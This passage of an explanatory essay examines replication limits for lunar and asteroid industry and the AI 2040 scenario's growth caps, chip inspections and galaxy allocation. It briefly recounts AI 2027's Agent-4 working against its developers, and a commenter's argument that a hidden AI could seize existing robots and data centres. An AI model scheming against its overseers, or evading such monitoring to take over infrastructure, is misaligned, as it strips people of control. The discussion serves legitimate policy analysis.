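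Asteroids contain the elements for solar cells and electronics, and engineers can already print both. But the printers weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe, and are hard to copy. A probe that carried one would need more power, more material and extra machines to make the printer's parts.

The first probe therefore carries a stock of imported parts, and copying stops when they run out. At a launch price of $14,000 a kilogram, launching it becomes cheaper than launching ordinary probes after about 17 copies. If closure rose to 75%, this would take only seven copies. Borgue and Hein give no replication time, so their design is evidence about closure but not about doubling times.

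### Launch capacity as a limit on growth

At 95% closure, each tonne of new equipment needs 50 kilograms from Earth. This hardly matters for a 100-tonne factory, which needs five tonnes to copy itself. But imports grow in proportion to the industry, and eventually rockets can't carry enough. If they can land F tonnes a year and closure is c, then

new equipment per year ≤ F / (1 − c)

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one tonne near the Moon's poles takes four tonnes in low Earth orbit, so the 2024 launch rate of 2,000 tonnes a year could land 500 tonnes a year. At 95% closure, where 5% of the mass of new equipment comes from Earth, this would support 10,000 tonnes of new equipment a year. An industry that doubles every year adds equipment at an annual rate of 0.69 times its current mass, so it would reach this limit at about 14,000 tonnes (10,000 / 0.69).

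| Closure | Most new equipment per year, in tonnes | Size at which launches limit a one-year doubling, in tonnes | Doublings from 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,700 | 2,400 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 5,000 | 7,200 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 10,000 | 14,000 | 7.2 |
| 99% | 50,000 | 72,000 | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 500,000 | 720,000 | 12.8 |

Beyond that size, the industry would add the same amount every year instead of doubling, unless launch capacity also grew. Cutting the imported share tenfold would allow only 3.3 more doublings. This is why Metzger and colleagues want chip factories on the Moon within a few generations. In their model, launches grow exponentially even if chips are the only thing still imported from Earth.

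If launch capacity grows, industry on the Moon can keep growing at the same rate, but no faster. An economy on Earth that doubled every year could presumably double its launches every year too, so lunar industry with 95% closure could also double every year, but it couldn't keep doubling every month. A Dyson swarm would need almost perfect closure, since even 5% of the thin-film version would weigh about 15,000 times as much as everything humans have built.

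The *LunA-10 Government Integration Team Framework* (2025), from the US military research agency DARPA, projects that local resource use will be fully working in years 6 to 10 of a lunar economy. After year 10, it projects production of more than 100 tons of oxygen a month, with little mass imported from Earth. These projections are plans rather than test results, and they don't change the inputs to the replication models. Oxygen makes up 41% of the soil in the maria and is much easier to produce than a motor or a chip.

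### What full automation would change

Full automation would remove the need for human control. Borgue and Hein name AI as one of three technologies that limit their design, and they keep the probe small partly so that people on Earth can manage it. In Metzger's model, people operate the first robots despite a 2.5-second signal delay, and the number of operators has to grow with the industry. *Space Solar Power Review* (1982) objected more broadly that no economy had ever grown as fast as such plans required, and that human productivity seemed to limit growth. AI-controlled robots would answer much of that objection.

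AI workers would also speed up design. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) proposes a factory that people supervise and that imports its most complicated machines. Shubov thinks that designing the equipment to shape and assemble parts might take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. A million AI workers as good as human experts could do 300,000 expert-years of work in under four months, but some of this work involves experiments, which take time regardless of the number of workers.

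Better repair would speed up growth by keeping old machines working. Metzger and colleagues assume that most equipment retires after building the next generation, an assumption they call overly conservative.

AI can't shorten the lunar night. Builders could add energy storage, but the factory would have to copy the storage too. They could also choose high ground near the poles, where Metzger's model assumes power is available 70% of the time, but such ground is scarce.

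Lunar soil contains little carbon, and AI cannot change that. Soil in the maria has about 100 parts per million, so getting a kilogram of carbon for plastics means processing about 10 tonnes of soil. Polar ice is a richer source, but Metzger and colleagues warn that it is limited and want to move industry to the asteroids as quickly as possible. Their plan for Ceres uses six spacecraft to carry a 72-tonne seed, and the fleet would burn about 1,400 tonnes of propellant to change orbits.

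## AI 2040: growth under an international agreement

Most estimates of an industrial explosion give the speed an economy could reach without restraint. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, describes governments that deliberately limit that speed. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that American leaders make good decisions throughout, while other countries behave as the authors think they would. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

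### What the two governments agree

In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the agreement delays it to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal comes about. In the late 2020s the US government decides that it is losing control of AI, but it fears that slowing down alone would give China the lead, so it proposes joint rules. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

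Both countries stop training new models while they negotiate. They then allow training to resume below a capability ceiling, which they raise at the same time and rate. Companies still compete for customers but must publish how they train their models. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of AIs at this level then work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Around 2040, governments become confident in the solution and give aligned AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

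### Growth of about one doubling a year

By 2032–33, the economy in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year, doubling every 13 or 14 months. Countries limit growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, which fixes the total and lets holders trade permits. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and would grow faster without the limits that governments negotiate on AI progress and robot production.

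These figures are roughly consistent. Ten doublings would multiply the economy by 1,024, while a 200-fold increase takes only 7.6 doublings, or average growth of 70% a year. If the first two years of the decade added little, the other eight would need growth of 94% a year, just under the cap.

The scenario's "citizen's dividend", a payment to people who have mostly lost their jobs, grows much faster, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, or six doublings in two years. Governments peg it to computing power because the prices of most other goods are collapsing, so it is a poor measure of how many houses or machines the economy makes.

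AI 2040's growth figures look optimistic for physical production. In Binder's transition model, the second doubling of electricity generation takes two years even with full automation from the first day, or about 41% growth a year. AI 2040 has world GDP growing at twice that rate before its AIs reach the level of top experts. GDP can grow faster than electricity generation because it includes software, research and other cognitive work, but AI 2040's figures would require it to do so by a wide margin.

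The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*) also considers the projections too optimistic, though not crazy, but thinks the plan would still make sense if the economy grew much more slowly. That seems right, because the case for the deal depends on how dangerous AI becomes, not on how quickly robots multiply. The robot forecasts are also among the less transparent parts of the projections. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 calls the plan excellent overall but wishes these forecasts were explained in more detail.

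By a rough calculation, if energy use rose 200-fold along with GDP, it would reach 4 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 3.3% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Generating that much with reactors would warm the planet by a little over two degrees before climate feedbacks. If energy use instead kept the relationship it has had with GDP over the past 75 years, it would rise about 36-fold, to 0.6% of absorbed sunlight. In either case, industry could stay on Earth until 2040. But if energy use then doubled every year, it would reach 10% of absorbed sunlight within two to four years.

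### AI 2027 and the race without a deal

*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, came out in April 2025 and describes what would happen under competition instead of an agreement. As 80,000 Hours retells it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of AI to build the next. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, and a year's worth of progress takes a week.

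OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of ten company executives and officials must decide whether to freeze it, knowing that China is only two months behind. In the ending the authors thought most likely, the race continues and humanity dies out.

A two-month lead matters much more in AI research than in manufacturing. In an economy that doubles every year, a country two months ahead has only 12% more output, but at the speed of Agent-4 in AI 2027, two months is almost nine years' worth of AI research. The pressure to race in that scenario therefore comes first from software, and the winner can use its better AI to design robots and run factories. This is why the deal in AI 2040 controls AI training as well as the number of robots.

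Alexander describes the choice as one between nanobots eating the solar system in 2033 and cures for cancer in 2035. The 2033 date is rhetorical and not calculated, but it shows how much faster he expects events to move without a deal.

### Binder's case that restraint won't last

Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but that stopping one would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build in a more permissive state, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and the AI to run them. The temptation to break the ban would never go away, because a country that did so would be vastly richer within a few years. In an economy that doubles every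 year, a two-year head start means four times the production of a rival.

This argument is strongest against a ban. AI 2040 instead caps growth at one doubling a year, which is about as fast as Binder thinks an automated economy could grow with present methods. A country would therefore gain little or nothing at first by breaking the cap.

Better technology would change this. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one keeps to the cap while the other grows faster.

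| Doubling time of the country that breaks the cap | Its size relative to the other after six months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 45 times | 2,048 times |

With doublings every six or nine months, the other country would have a year or more to notice a violation and respond. If industry could double every month, as Kokotajlo assumed for Mercury, inspectors would have to catch a violation within weeks. The cap therefore becomes harder to enforce as technology improves.

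Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. After ten years the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one, and the United States could easily crush China. The scenario deals with this partly by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. The countries also rebalance their shares of the world's robots.

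### How inspectors would verify the deal

The AI Futures Project proposes controlling chips to prevent cheating. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to each other's factories. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the others. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of all existing chips.

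Both sides would then move their chips to licensed data centres, where monitoring devices and foreign auditors could check what the chips were doing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology would take one or two years to get ready. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

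Control of chips also partly addresses Binder's point about other countries. A government that bought robots but had no advanced chips would struggle to run them, at least while the most capable AI needed a data centre. The scenario also gives these governments a reason to join the agreement by offering them access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

Someone could still train a secret AI on the remaining 1.5% of chips. AI 2040 calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. If declared computing power doubled every year while the hidden stock stayed the same, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to 0.05% in five years. Even then, better training methods could let the project build a dangerous system with the chips it already had.

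Factories would be harder to hide than chips. A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement, who favoured destroying the chip supply chain, argued that a hidden AI would need to build robots, data centres and drones before it could overpower anyone, and that other countries would notice and bomb what it built. But the commenter thought AI 2040 weakened this defence, because its world would already be full of robots and data centres, and a hidden AI could try to take over some of them instead of building its own.

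AI 2040 treats the agreement as temporary. It cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons for a few decades and expired in 2026. Chips and training methods would also keep improving, until a laboratory with ordinary academic equipment could train a dangerous system and inspectors could no longer find every computer that mattered. The aim in the scenario is therefore to finish alignment work within a decade or two.

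Like Binder, the AI Futures Project expects restraint to fail eventually, but it thinks restraint could last long enough to be useful. That depends largely on how quickly AI training gets cheaper. The deal regulates new training methods in order to slow this. The commenter who favoured destroying the chip supply chain predicted that slow agencies, diplomatic quarrels and lenient regulators would prevent the deal from cutting the rate of progress by more than half.

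### If the deal breaks down

Allowing the economy to grow makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, because the race would restart with far more computing power. Davidson has called this the "dry tinder" problem. The scenario addresses it through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal failed, each side would destroy its data centres before the other could take them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before.

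According to hardlyworking1, Larsen accepts in one of the scenario's supplements that building so many data centres is wise only if faster progress brings large benefits and both verification and the plan to destroy the data centres are reliable.

Destroying computing power would not undo the industrial growth. After five doublings, there would be 32 times as much industry as before, including robots, power plants and factories that could make more chips. In Binder's model, the AI that controls the robots runs in data centres, so losing them would stop much of the machine economy. The idle equipment would then be available to whichever side rebuilt its computers first.

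Politics might prevent the deal from starting. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz expects China to accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that preserves an American lead. Mowshowitz writes that, if so, there may be no terms both countries would sign, though desperate times could change that. Another critic doubts that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because American forces could easily reach the centres.

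### Dividing up space after 2040

Large-scale expansion into space comes after superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI 2040 moves it to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because, Alexander says, its writers worried that auctions for galaxies would put off readers in Washington. On Astral Codex Ten, he describes superintelligences and governments planning humanity's future among the stars together, but gives no launch rates or doubling times. If the limit of one doubling a year still applied, Kokotajlo's four-year project to take Mercury apart would last 48 years.

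The scenario allots resources by agreement instead of leaving them to whoever arrives first. That would remove the advantage that worried Davidson, who thought a leading country might take most of the solar system. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical post on LessWrong from July 2026, describes the main proposals. People would receive claims to cosmic resources and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. One option is to release 10% of the resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. A tenth might also go to people who had behaved altruistically.

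Owners would need a way to enforce these claims across enormous distances. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star could carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* argues that a central authority would not be enough because its help would arrive too late. Each inhabited system would therefore need its own enforcer, able to prevent violations with complete reliability.

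The critical post objects to letting people trade their claims to galaxies for assets on Earth, because those who were rich when AGI arrived could buy up other people's claims and keep them for ever. Everyone else would be rich by present standards but permanently poorer than the buyers. The post argues that this is worse than having fewer luxuries, because usable energy would determine how long a person could live. By this reasoning, someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could live about a thousand times as long.

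The concern has a precedent in Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, and many sold them cheaply. Within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The prospect of a permanent division could also encourage people to take reckless risks to get rich before AGI arrives. The supplement similarly warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

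One of the two changes the post proposes is to ban people from selling, leasing or borrowing against their share, as the law already bans the sale of organs. This would block some trades that both sides wanted, but it deals directly with the Russian problem.

The other is to leave most resources unallocated. Governments would assign everything within 1,000 light-years now, and future competitions or civic processes would assign each further shell, 1,000 light-years thick. The next shell alone has seven times the volume of the region assigned now, so later generations would decide nearly everything. A commenter replied that people could win those later rounds by cloning themselves. The post's author suggested counting a person's clones as one claimant.

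Other readers doubted that property would work this way. One argued that great inequality never stays fixed, because the rich use their wealth to change the laws and take more. *On owning galaxies*, an earlier post on LessWrong, calls it a failure of imagination to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. A commenter on that post agreed that they might not survive, but thought they could if AI systems kept following their developers' specifications, which are unlikely to call for redistributing all wealth.

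One of the scenario's authors gave a partial answer while replying to a different criticism in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. The author wrote that the epilogue is meant to make one possible outcome concrete, and that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AIs that are good enough at philosophy to answer them. That makes the auction of galaxies less of a commitment, but it leaves open whether people should be able to sell their claims. The author also conceded that AIs might not become good at philosophy by default.
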